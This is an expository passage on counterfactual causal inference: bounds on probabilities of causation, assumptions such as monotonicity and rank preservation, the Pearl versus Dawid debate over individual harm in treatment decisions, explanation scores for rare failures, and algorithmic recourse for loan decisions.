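A larger sample makes the estimates of the two bounds more accurate, but it does not narrow the interval between the true bounds. The estimates also tend to be biased, because each bound is the largest or smallest of several quantities. Suppose that the true recovery rate is 50% in both arms of a trial, so the lower bound on the share helped is max(0, p1 - p0) = 0. In a trial with 100 patients per arm, the estimated difference will be positive about half the time and negative about half the time, by chance. The formula keeps the positive errors but replaces the negative ones with 0. The estimated lower bound is therefore nearly 3% on average, even though the true share helped could be zero. Estimated upper bounds tend to be too low for the same reason, so the estimated interval tends to be too narrow.

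*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data is needed to estimate each bound within a chosen margin of error. When one of the quantities in a bound is clearly the largest or smallest, the errors approximately follow a bell curve and standard methods work. When two are tied, the errors no longer follow that curve, and the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a simulation that makes small random changes to the estimated probabilities and measures how the bound changes. PN and PS are also difficult to estimate because both involve dividing by the frequency of an observed combination. If that combination is rare, as death among drug users was in the lawsuit, a small error in a death rate becomes a large error in the bound.

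Deja handles ties by splitting the data, using one part to choose the quantity for each bound and the other to estimate its value. This way, the same chance error cannot influence both steps. In simulations, confidence intervals from this method contained the true value of each bound in 93% to 100% of samples, compared with 78.5% to 100% for intervals computed without the split. The intervals from the split data were also wider.

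## Assumptions that turn the limits into a single answer

Many analyses give a single counterfactual answer where the data alone allow a range. The extra precision usually comes from an assumption about how each person's outcome with treatment relates to that same person's outcome without it. A trial never shows both outcomes for one person, so its results cannot confirm such an assumption, though they can sometimes refute it.

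### One trial, three answers

Suppose a large randomised trial measures a score. Without treatment, scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With treatment, they follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. One untreated person scored 1. What would this person have scored with treatment?

A score of 1 is one standard deviation above the untreated average. If people keep their rank, this person would also have been one standard deviation above the treated average, at 1 + 2 = 3. If ranks reverse, the person would have been one standard deviation below it, at 1 - 2 = -1. If the two scores are independent, knowing the untreated score doesn't help predict the treated one, which could have fallen anywhere on the treated bell curve.

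| Pairing | This person's score with treatment | People who would score higher with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank: Y_1 = 1 + 2Y_0 | 3 | 84% |
| Independent | centred on 1, standard deviation 2 | 67% |
| Reversed rank: Y_1 = 1 - 2Y_0 | -1 | 63% |

Every row has an average effect of 1 and matches both bell curves exactly, so a larger trial would not show which row is correct. But the treatment would have raised this person's score by 2 under one pairing and lowered it by 2 under another.

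Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, give formulas that work for any continuous outcome. F_0 and F_1 convert a score into a rank, the share of people who score no higher, without and with treatment:

Same rank: Y_1 = F_1⁻¹(F_0(Y_0))

Reversed rank: Y_1 = F_1⁻¹(1 - F_0(Y_0))

### Monotonicity

For yes/no outcomes, the usual assumption is monotonicity, meaning that there are no "harmed" cases. Epidemiologists often call it "no prevention" because their outcome is usually a disease, so a "harmed" case would be a person whom the exposure protected.

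If nobody is harmed, the share helped is exactly p1 - p0. Tian and Pearl show that their lower bounds on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency also become exact values. Without confounding, PN is then 1 - 1/RR, so the courts' doubled-risk rule holds in both directions, with PN above 1/2 exactly when RR is above 2. In the drug trial with 16 deaths per 1,000 in one arm and 14 in the other, PN lies between 1/8 and 1 without monotonicity and equals 1/8 with it.

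The assumption is plausible for peanuts and allergic reactions, since it is hard to see how avoiding peanuts could cause one. It is doubtful for voting reminders, which may annoy some people so much that they don't vote.

A trial refutes monotonicity if the treatment lowers the recovery rate, either overall or in a subgroup defined by pre-treatment traits. The patients who tested positive in the earlier blood test example are such a subgroup.

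Records of people's own choices provide another test of monotonicity. If the treatment never prevents recovery, the overall recovery rate r when people choose for themselves must lie between p0, the rate if nobody had the treatment, and p1, the rate if everybody had it. If half of patients recover in each arm of a trial but everyone recovers when patients choose, the test fails. Either monotonicity is false or, as Tian and Pearl point out, the trial and the records describe different populations.

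Passing the test proves little. Model B passes it, although the treatment harms half of all patients in that model.

Monotonicity is also easily confused with the weaker claim that a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) shows that this claim implies the same inequalities, so the test cannot distinguish the two. But they can give different answers. Suppose every patient has a 60% chance of recovery with treatment and a 50% chance without it, and the two outcomes are independent. Then 30% of patients would recover only with treatment and 20% only without it. Under monotonicity, the figures would be 10% and 0%.

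### Rank preservation

Rank preservation is the assumption that a person who does better than another without treatment also does better with it. Kawakami and Tian use a version called comonotonicity, which allows ties. For yes/no outcomes, comonotonicity means that the treatment harms nobody or helps nobody, so monotonicity is a special case.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, apply the assumption within groups of people who share the same traits. Ordinary records are then enough if those traits account for all confounding. But the choice of traits can change the answer. The person who scored 1 is well above average overall, but may be at the median of a group of similar people. If the treated scores in that group have a median of 2, the answer is 2 instead of 3.

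Kawakami and Tian consider it plausible that ranks are preserved when two treatments differ only in dose, length or mode of delivery. They suggest that ranks may reverse in remedial education, which mainly benefits weaker students. But a course can help weaker students most and still leave everyone in the same order, because ranks reverse only if the weaker students overtake the stronger ones.

Even an ideal randomised trial can't verify rank preservation, as *Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) points out, but a trial can refute it. Dong and Shen (2015), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, reason that if treatment doesn't change anyone's rank, it can't change the distribution of ranks among people who share any given set of traits. For example, if graduates rank near the top of the untreated arm but in the middle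 of the treated arm, some people must have changed rank.

Dong and Shen applied this test to a large US job-training programme and strongly rejected rank preservation for both sexes. Men changed rank throughout the earnings distribution, and women mainly at its lower end. When the researchers repeated the test with age as the outcome, which training cannot change, they found no such shifts. *Testing Rank Similarity* (Frandsen and Lefgren, 2018) found systematic changes in rank in a Tennessee experiment on class size.

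The test can miss rank changes unrelated to the recorded traits. In the three-answer example, a trait that does not predict scores would have the same distribution of ranks in both arms under all three pairings.

Luck can also change a person's rank. Dong and Shen imagine a group of students and exact copies of them who take the same exam. Each student has the same ability as their copy, but the two would still often get different scores. Dong and Shen's statistical test therefore also covers rank similarity, a weaker assumption that allows random shifts around a person's usual rank. Rank similarity can support an expected effect for a person, but it doesn't give the exact score the person would have had.

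### Additive noise

An additive-noise model writes the outcome as Y = f(X) + U, where U is an individual error term. This equation keeps everyone's rank and also implies that the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. For the person who scored 1, it would give 1 + 1 = 2.

Here the trial refutes the assumption, because adding the same amount to every score cannot double the standard deviation. Any difference in spread or shape between the two arms would rule it out, but equal spreads would not confirm it. If treated scores also had a standard deviation of 1, additive noise would still give an answer of 2, but reversed ranks would give 0 and fit the trial data just as well.

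Additive noise is plausible for a fixed payment of $500, which raises everyone's income by $500 if nobody changes how much they work. If f also depends on recorded traits, the effect needs to be equal only among people who share them, and the investigator should compare spreads within each group.

A looser version, Y = m(X) + s(X)U with s always positive, also lets the treatment change the spread. It fits the trial, with Y_0 = U and Y_1 = 1 + 2U, and gives the answer 3 because multiplying by a positive number keeps everyone in the same order.

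### Invertible and increasing mechanisms

A mechanism is invertible if, under each action, different values of the background factor produce different outcomes. Abduction can then recover the exact value of the background factor from the action and the observed outcome, so the three-step calculation gives a single number.

That number can still be wrong, because different invertible equations can fit the same trial. With Y_0 = U, both Y_1 = 1 + 2U and Y_1 = 1 - 2U fit, but for a patient with Y_0 = 1 they give Y_1 = 3 and Y_1 = -1. Models A and B are also invertible, and they give different counterfactual outcomes for every patient.

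To get a unique answer, the investigator must also assume that the outcome either rises with the background factor U under every action or falls with U under every action. For a continuous outcome, this assumption implies rank preservation, so the same tests apply. Wu and colleagues show that rank preservation is slightly weaker than this assumption, because it lets U differ between the two actions as long as people stay in the same order.

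The assumption is more plausible when a single trait, such as the severity of an illness, drives the outcome under both actions, and less plausible when people differ in several ways. In the first treatment example, patients differed both in their ability to recover alone and in their response to the drug, and we cannot infer both from one recovery record. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that there is no general guarantee of a unique counterfactual answer when there are several background factors.

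When an outcome has several parts, such as two scores, there is no single way to rank people on all of them at once. *Flow IV* (2025) assumes a triangular structure, in which the first score depends on one background factor and the second depends on that factor and another. The answer can then depend on which score comes first. Suppose two scores are independent without treatment and have a correlation of 0.6 with it, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both arms. For someone with untreated scores of 1 and 0, putting the first score first gives treated scores of 1 and 0.6, while putting the second first gives 0.8 and 0. Categorical outcomes have no natural order, and researchers often assume the Gumbel-max mechanism for them.

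### When two models agree on everything

Chen and Du define a relationship between models, exogenous isomorphism, that guarantees the same answer to every causal question. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if the values of each background factor in one can be relabelled, one for one, so that the distribution of the background factors and all the equations match those of the other. Recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius is a one-for-one relabelling.

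Two models are isomorphic only if the same relabelling of U matches them under every action. Matching the model with Y_1 = 1 + 2U to the one with Y_1 = 1 - 2U would require keeping U for untreated people but replacing it with -U for treated people, so the models are not isomorphic, and their counterfactual answers differ.

Chen and Du prove that observational data determine every counterfactual answer under three main assumptions. The investigator must know the causal order of the variables, the background factors of different variables must be independent, and every equation must be triangular and monotonic. When a variable is a single number, the last condition means that it always rises, or always falls, with its own background factor, whatever the values of its causes. Several earlier results are special cases of this result, including one in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective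 Causal Models* (2023).

They also trained neural networks on observational data from simulated systems that satisfied these assumptions. For one network design, the average counterfactual error over 50 systems was 0.46. It rose to 0.53 when the network allowed dependent background factors, to 0.67 without the triangular structure, and to 0.79 with the causal order reversed. These results support the theorem, but simulations cannot show how often real systems meet its conditions.

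In *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) drop the requirement of a constant direction, which can fail in robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object left or right depending on where the robot touches it. They require only that each mechanism be invertible and that the relabelling between any two models that fit the data be the same in every context. They prove that, for invertible models with the same causal order and observational distribution, having the same relabelling in every context is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism.

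Observational data cannot establish that condition. For any invertible model with a continuous background factor, reversing the factor's ranks in some contexts gives another invertible model with the same observational distribution. Knowledge of where the direction changes has to come from another source, such as the physics of contact.

In simulations where the direction flipped at a threshold, Tan and colleagues' method had an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a model with a fixed direction. In a simulated pushing task where flips mattered less, its predictions of whether the push would have succeeded were right in only 56% of cases, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

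### What neural networks add

The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues, which use random inputs as background factors, can learn relationships too complicated to write down by hand, but they do not remove the problem of pairing.

Suppose we train a network on millions of results from the three-answer trial until it reproduces both bell curves perfectly. If its design makes the score increase with a single random input, its counterfactual answer will be 3. If it uses separate random inputs for treated and untreated scores, it will give a spread of answers around 1. Testing on new trial data would not show which design is right, because both would pass.

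A narrow predicted range does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Under the conditions in *CAFE*, the prediction for a case can put all its probability on one outcome, but only because those conditions exclude the other pairings.

However, neural networks can help reveal disagreement between models. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) describes a procedure that searches among models that fit the data for the one with the highest answer and the one with the lowest. If the two answers match, the data and the causal graph determine the answer. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* proves that an algorithm based on neural causal models can correctly decide, in general settings, whether they do. If the two answers differ, they can serve as bounds, and *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) reviews several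 methods that use networks this way.

The same limits apply to generated images. In *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022) turn an image into a noise pattern by a reversible process, then use that pattern to generate a version of the image that belongs to a different class. The noise pattern stands in for the background factors. Sanchez and Tsaftaris judge the generated images by how realistic they look and how little they differ from the originals, but an image can be realistic and close to the original without showing what would have happened.

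Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels do not determine counterfactual images, even when the causal graph is available. For example, if most of the older people in a collection of faces are men, a program that edits a photograph to make a woman look older may also turn her into a man. The causal graph rules out this mistake because it shows that age does not affect gender, but it does not show how this particular woman would have aged. Pan and Bareinboim therefore use approximate methods that preserve the features a user wants to keep. For high-dimensional outcomes such as images, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) obtains a unique answer by adding conditions that extend rank preservation.

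### Checking a single answer

An investigator who sees a single counterfactual answer should first name the assumption behind it and say what it implies about individuals. For example, "We used an additive-noise model" can be restated as "We assumed that the treatment changes everyone's score by the same amount", which a doctor or teacher can dispute. The investigator should then run any test the data allow, such as comparing spreads, comparing ranks within subgroups, or comparing r with p0 and p1.

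The investigator should then vary the assumption. In the three-answer example, suppose that the two scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation c. For a person who scored 1 without treatment, the treated score has mean 1 + 2c and standard deviation 2√(1 - c²):

| Correlation | Average treated score | Standard deviation | Chance that treatment would have raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
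| -1 | -1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 91% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

We therefore need to assume only a positive correlation to conclude that this person would probably have benefited, but a perfect one to get an exact score of 3. Copula models describe how a person's ranks under different actions are related, so we can use them to do the same analysis for outcomes with other distributions.

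The report should give both the resulting range and the range that the data allow without the assumption, which can be much wider. Under the three pairings, 63% to 84% of people would score higher with treatment, but under other pairings the share can range from about 34.5% to 95.5%. The lower limit comes from treating a score above 1.18 as a yes/no outcome. With treatment, 46.4% of people score above 1.18, compared with 11.9% without it, so treatment must raise the scores of at least 34.5%. The upper limit is 95.5% because 7.7% score below -1.85 with treatment and 3.2% without it, so treatment must lower the scores of at least 4.5%. For one particular person, the trial sets no limits, because a pairing can match an untreated score of 1 with any treated score.

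*Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes a way to relax monotonicity by allowing a small share of exceptions. In the drug trial, if the drug saves at most 1 patient in 1,000, it kills between 2 and 3 per 1,000, and PN for a patient who died in the treated arm is between 1/8 and 3/16. PN would exceed one half only if the drug saved more than 6 of the 14 patients per 1,000 who would die without it. Someone who knows how the drug works may be able to judge whether that is credible.

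## When the interventional answer is the one to use

Researchers disagree about whether a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how a patient's two potential outcomes are paired. Some doubt that there is any fact about the pairing.

### A drug that saves some men and kills others

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that a doctor choosing a treatment needs the counterfactual answer. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. For women the figures are 48.9% and 21%, so a doctor who saw only the trial would treat men and women alike.

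Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it. Combining the trial data with these observations narrows the bounds described earlier to single values. The drug helps 49% of men and harms 21%, while it helps 27.9% of women and harms none.

Subtraction shows where these figures come from:

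| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% (observed) | 0% (calculated) |
| Men who decline it | 30% | 0% (calculated) | 70% (observed) |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% (observed) | 0% (calculated) |
| Women who decline it | 30% | 100% (calculated) | 70% (observed) |

The drug would have killed the 70% of decliners who survive without it. Decliners make up 30% of men, so the drug harms 21% of all men. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but a man has to weigh a 21% chance that it will kill him. They add that if doctors found a marker for the men whom the drug harms and treated only the others, 70% of all men would survive.

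Mueller and Pearl think a drug's effects on individuals matter to patients even when its average effect on survival is zero. Suppose a drug relieves pain and the death rate is 10% with or without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They expect the second possibility to frighten off people who can bear the pain and to give hope to people who cannot.

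### Why expected outcomes may be enough

The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Their own rule is to compare survival rates with and without treatment among patients who share all the traits the doctor knows about this patient, and choose the option with the higher rate. No other rule that uses the same information saves more people. Under both accounts, the risk of death is 10% with or without the pain drug, so the choice depends only on the pain relief. A patient who declines the drug only under the second account must mind dying from the drug more than dying from the disease.

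The difference between the two survival rates equals the share of people helped minus the share harmed. Anyone who gives equal weight to a life saved and a life lost needs only this difference, which a trial provides, and doesn't need to know how each person's two potential outcomes are paired.

With unequal weights, the pairing matters again. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean treating only when the chance of helping is more than three times the chance of harming. For men, 49% is less than three times 21%, so this doctor would withhold the drug. Survival would then be 21% instead of 49%, which means 280 more deaths for every 1,000 men. (They note that an earlier blog post by the authors of the drug example contained a similar argument with a weight of 2.)

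Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trace the extra weight to a moral judgement that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A patient may hold that view, but if policymakers adopt it, more people will die in general, and no audit can check the result because nobody learns which patients the treatment harmed. The medical maxim does not settle the matter either. If two treatments are equally good on average, a doctor can prescribe either and meet the accepted standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other one.

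### The patient's own choice as information

Another reply is that the drug example compares the two approaches unfairly. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out that the counterfactual analysis uses the records of people's choices, while the interventional analysis uses only the trial. When they treat a patient's intended choice as another trait, they find that the drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would decline it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would choose it. A doctor who asked each man what he wanted and followed his answer would achieve 70% survival, as much as the hoped-for marker could.

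They prove that this agreement is general. The trial and the records together show that a treatment harms somebody if and only if they show that it does harm on average either among people who would choose it or among people who would decline it. This is because each term that the records add to the lower bound on harm is the average loss of survival from treatment within one of these two groups, weighted by the group's size. The result covers only whether the data reveal harm, not how much harm there is or how much weight it deserves.

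Both analyses require the trial and the records to describe the same population, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. But the patients in the two parts differed substantially at the start, and even the results for lumiracoxib differed between them. The patients in a trial and a survey are likely to differ more.

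Tian and Pearl add a patient, B, to their story of the lawsuit over Mr A's death. B survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it, since only 0.2% of users died. In the trial, the risk was 1.6%. Tian and Pearl recommend using the probability of sufficiency instead, which could be as high as 3.1%. But most of the correction comes from knowing that B used to decline the drug. People who decline it would have a 3% death rate if they took it, and that rate is an ordinary group average. The probability of sufficiency also uses B's survival, so it describes the period B has already lived through. It applies to next year only if B's response to the drug stays the same, which Dawid and Senn also question.

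The bounds on harm have a use even for people who reject the counterfactual reading. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, treat them as limits on how far a doctor's judgement could improve on treating everyone, since a perfect doctor would withhold treatment only from the patients it harms. They also ask how many real doctors could do better than the trial's recommendation. Suppose that treating everyone raises survival by 25 points over treating no one, while usual care raises it by only 5. If no doctor does worse than treating no one, at most 20% of consultations can be with a doctor who matches or beats treating everyone. A larger share would push the average gain above 5 points. (The calculation assumes that doctors who treat more readily do not see different kinds of patients.)

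### Counting harm as a separate cost

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) defend the extra weight and want AI systems to be able to apply it. In their main example, half of patients die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

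They define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Harm is the expected amount by which people would have been better off under the default, counting only those who would have been better off. Benefit is defined in the opposite way, so that:

expected utility of the action - expected utility of the default = expected benefit - expected harm

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a treatment's average effect is the share of patients it saves minus the share it kills. Both treatments have an average effect of 0.3, which is 0.3 - 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 - 0.1 for treatment 2. A decision-maker who subtracts an extra penalty for harm will therefore choose treatment 1.

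The objection about extra deaths does not apply to this example, because the choice causes none. But trials alone could not show that treatment 1 is harmless. They would find 80% survival with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 2 whether treatment 1 harmed no patients or as many as 20% of them. We know it is harmless here because the example also describes how each treatment works.

Another example shows how harm differs from risk. Alice has invested $80, and an AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss. One that penalises variability shrinks or cancels the investment and never makes the $10 trade, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. One that penalises harm never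 lowers Alice's expected return, and it makes the $10 trade if the penalty is large enough.

Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes leads to needless harm after some change in how actions affect outcomes. Even if the system retrains after that change, the best action by that objective does more harm than an alternative that is at least as good for the user. The theorem uses their counterfactual definition of harm, so someone who rejects that definition need not be concerned by it.

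They also apply the penalty to a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. A heavy penalty lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, and a dose that gives up 2% of the average improvement can avoid 90% of the harm. These figures depend on an equation that fixes the pairing by assuming a patient's error term is the same at every dose.

Counting the people harmed can also rank treatments in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three options for tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

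| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

No matter how the outcomes are paired, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with nothing, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with nothing. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose could therefore move from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though most patients would do better with nothing.

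Expected utility cannot rank options in a circle because it gives each option a single number. Someone must still decide how much better each outcome is than the next, and Sawant and Stensrud show that different answers can put the three options in any order. The harm penalty of Richens and colleagues also gives each option a single number as long as the default stays the same. Its rankings become circular when each new treatment becomes the default for the next comparison.

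### Whether there is a fact to know

Both sides have so far spoken as if every patient had an outcome under the action not taken. Dawid challenged that idea in 2000, and Dawid and Senn restate his objection. They argue that a pair of outcomes exists before treatment only if the state of the world and the laws of physics already fix what would happen either way. Even then, conditions that arise after treatment are hard to account for. We also cannot learn from trial data how the two outcomes are related. A doctor has to predict from the information actually available, and Dawid and Senn call imagining what we could do with more information "just pointless".

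Pearl's side replies that we can learn something about the pairing from data, as in the earlier example where everyone recovered when patients chose for themselves. Mueller and Pearl add a case where everyone who chooses a drug dies and everyone who declines it survives. The drug then cures nobody, since being cured means surviving with the drug when one would have died without it. Mueller and Pearl also compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they call "indispensable even in the analysis of real quantities", in a published response that Sarvet and Stensrud quote. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that mathematicians have often found ways to do without imaginary numbers, and that their own analysis by intended choice does without counterfactuals.

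These replies show that assuming paired outcomes is useful and can have testable consequences, but not that the pairs exist. Among the men who decline the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. In a structural causal model, 70% of these men are certain to survive without the drug and 30% are certain to die. If survival is truly a matter of chance, each man might instead have a 70% chance of surviving without the drug and no chance with it. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, and no experiment of this kind could distinguish them. But when a man in this group has died after being given the drug, "Would he have lived without it?" has a yes or no answer only in the first case.

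*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) extends causal models to cover the second case by letting an equation allow several values instead of one. To answer a counterfactual question, we first record what each mechanism did with its actual inputs, and then make the change. A mechanism whose inputs stay the same repeats its actual result, while one whose inputs change can produce any value its equation allows. A result would have happened if it holds in every outcome this permits, and might have happened if it holds in at least one. In the coin bet, the player's guess is not an input to the toss, so the coin lands tails again and guessing tails would have won. For the man who died, treatment is an input to survival, so we can conclude only that he might have lived.

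Some chance in physics may be irreducible. Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, consider two observers who monitor the light from an atom. One sees her photon detector click and asks what a different kind of detector would have recorded. Standard quantum theory gives no definite answer, but Banerjee and colleagues calculate a probability for each possible record. They hold the other observer's results fixed between the actual and imagined cases. The click is evidence about those results, which bear on what the alternative detector would have shown, so the results serve part of the purpose that background factors serve in Pearl's models. Counterfactual questions can therefore remain distinct from interventional ones even without determinism, although their answers are probabilities.

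### Explaining a rare failure

An explanation of an event that has already happened can use interventional probabilities instead of counterfactuals. Haghighat and Janzing (2026) take this approach in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* because they want explanations that apply to more than one case and that others can test.

Their measure is the explanation score, which Oesterle and colleagues introduced in 2025. For a cause x and an event y:

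score = 1 - log P(y | do(x)) / log P(y)

The score is 1 if setting the cause makes the event certain, 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the event less likely.

Their example has the form Y = X AND N, where N is much rarer than X. Suppose that a server fails (Y) only when traffic is heavy (X) and a memory fault occurs (N). Traffic is heavy in 10% of hours, the fault occurs in 0.1% of hours, and the two are independent, so the server fails in 0.01% of hours. After a failure, we know that both conditions were present and that the server would have kept running without either one. The probability of necessity is therefore 1 for both, but their explanation scores differ:

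| | Heavy traffic (X) | Memory fault (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for this failure? | yes | yes |
| Chance of failure if someone brings it about | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Explanation score | 1 - 3/4 = 0.25 | 1 - 1/4 = 0.75 |

Haghighat and Janzing give heavy traffic a low score because it makes no difference in the vast majority of hours, when there is no fault. Anyone can check the scores by creating heavy traffic or memory faults on other occasions and counting the failures.

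The score is still related to necessity. If the cause never prevents the event and there is no confounding, they show that:

probability of necessity ≥ 1 - P(y)^score

With P(y) = 0.0001, this gives at least 0.9 for heavy traffic and 0.999 for the fault. When an event is very rare, even a modest score implies that the cause was probably necessary, because another sufficient cause is unlikely to have also been present. Necessity alone is therefore of little use for ranking the causes of a rare event.

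The score also extends to chains of events. Suppose a first event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and always leads to a second. The second leads to a third once in 1,000 times, and the third leads to a failure once in 100 times, so the failure has a probability of 1 in 100 million. Naming the first and third events as root causes gives the chain a score of 3/4, because only the last step remains surprising. The second event is just as rare as the first, but it adds nothing as a root cause because it always follows the first.

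### Choosing, blaming, compensating and learning

A person choosing an action needs the interventional answer for people who match them on every relevant trait they can observe, including what they are inclined to do. They need to know how the same person's outcomes under different actions are paired only if they care whether their own action causes a bad result. In that case, they should state how many extra bad results they would accept to avoid causing one.

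Blame involves two questions. Whether a doctor decided well is an interventional question, because it depends on the risks at the time. Whether the decision made the difference is a counterfactual one. The doctor whose eye treatment blinded one patient in a hundred decided well, but the decision did make the difference for the patient who went blind. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a reading of US malpractice law that almost removes the second question. Under this reading, a doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time of treatment that the harm would occur with the treatment and not without it. Experiments can reveal such certainties. A court that asks only what is more likely than not still needs the probability of necessity.

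Even a known counterfactual can mislead about what caused an outcome when there was a backup cause. In a standard example that Beckers discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people say that she broke it. Beckers's definition also counts her throw as a cause, because the bottle might have survived without it if the link from Billy's rock to the bottle were removed.

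Compensation for a loss depends on what the injured person would otherwise have had. Suppose that a hospital mistakenly gives Mueller and Pearl's drug to a man who had declined it, and he dies. Of the men who decline the drug, 70% survive without it, so the probability that he would have lived is 70%. If survival is truly a matter of chance, he lost a 70% chance of living, and a scheme that pays for lost chances could use that figure. The trial result, that the drug raises men's survival by 28 points, would misleadingly suggest that the mistake did him no harm.

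Learning from a failure takes both kinds of query. The counterfactual identifies what could have prevented this failure, and the interventional probabilities show how far that lesson applies to other cases. In 10,000 hours, the server has heavy traffic about 1,000 times, a memory fault about 10 times and one failure. Preventing either condition would prevent every failure, but to avoid one failure, engineers would have to limit traffic about 1,000 times or prevent about 10 memory faults. The explanation score does not include the cost of each measure. If limiting traffic is almost free and nobody knows how to prevent the fault, limiting traffic is the better repair despite its lower score.

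## Explaining a decision about a person and advising how to change it

When a bank's computer system refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know why and how to get a different decision. Researchers call advice on the second question "recourse". They describe both the explanation and the advice as counterfactual, but the word can refer to three different claims: that the system would have accepted a slightly different application, that an action would raise people's average chance of getting a loan, or that this applicant would have got the loan if they had taken the action.

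### The nearest accepted application

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining an automated decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of Alice, who earns $20,000 a year and would have qualified for a loan if she had earned $35,000.

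Anyone with access to the system can check this claim by entering the altered application. If the system always gives the same decision for the same input, we can see both outcomes for one case, which is impossible with a patient and a drug. But the claim is only about how the system responds to an application. Alice might find a job that pays $35,000 and still not get the loan, because the new job could also change her debts or her length of employment. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers point out in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) that the 2017 method keeps all other features at their actual values, even those that the change would affect.

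The nearest input is also only one way to describe a classifier. Amgoud and Cooper imagine a program that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. Hot weather would have changed the choice to the beach, but freezing weather was not necessary for the cinema, because the program also picks it in mild weather. They prove that no method can explain every decision if an explanation must be a part of the input that would change the result whatever replaced it. Nearly all existing methods instead look for one change that is enough to alter the result.

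### When one feature affects another

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how a change that satisfies the classifier can fail in the world. A bank grants a loan if an applicant's income exceeds their spending by at least 1. Both figures are relative to the population average, in arbitrary units. The model is:

Income ← U1

Spending ← α × income + U2

Loan ← 1 if income - spending ≥ 1, otherwise 0

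U1 and U2 are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bank refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, because the gap of 0.5 is below the required 1. If α is 0.5, the applicant spends half of any extra income, so income has to rise by 1 to bring the gap to 1. Income is then 2 and spending is 1. A rise of 0.5 would be enough if spending stayed the same, but spending would rise to 0.75, leaving a gap of only 0.75. For any α below 1, the necessary rise is 1/(2(1 - α)). If α is 1 or more, no rise is enough.

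With α = 0.5, the three claims about a loan have different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
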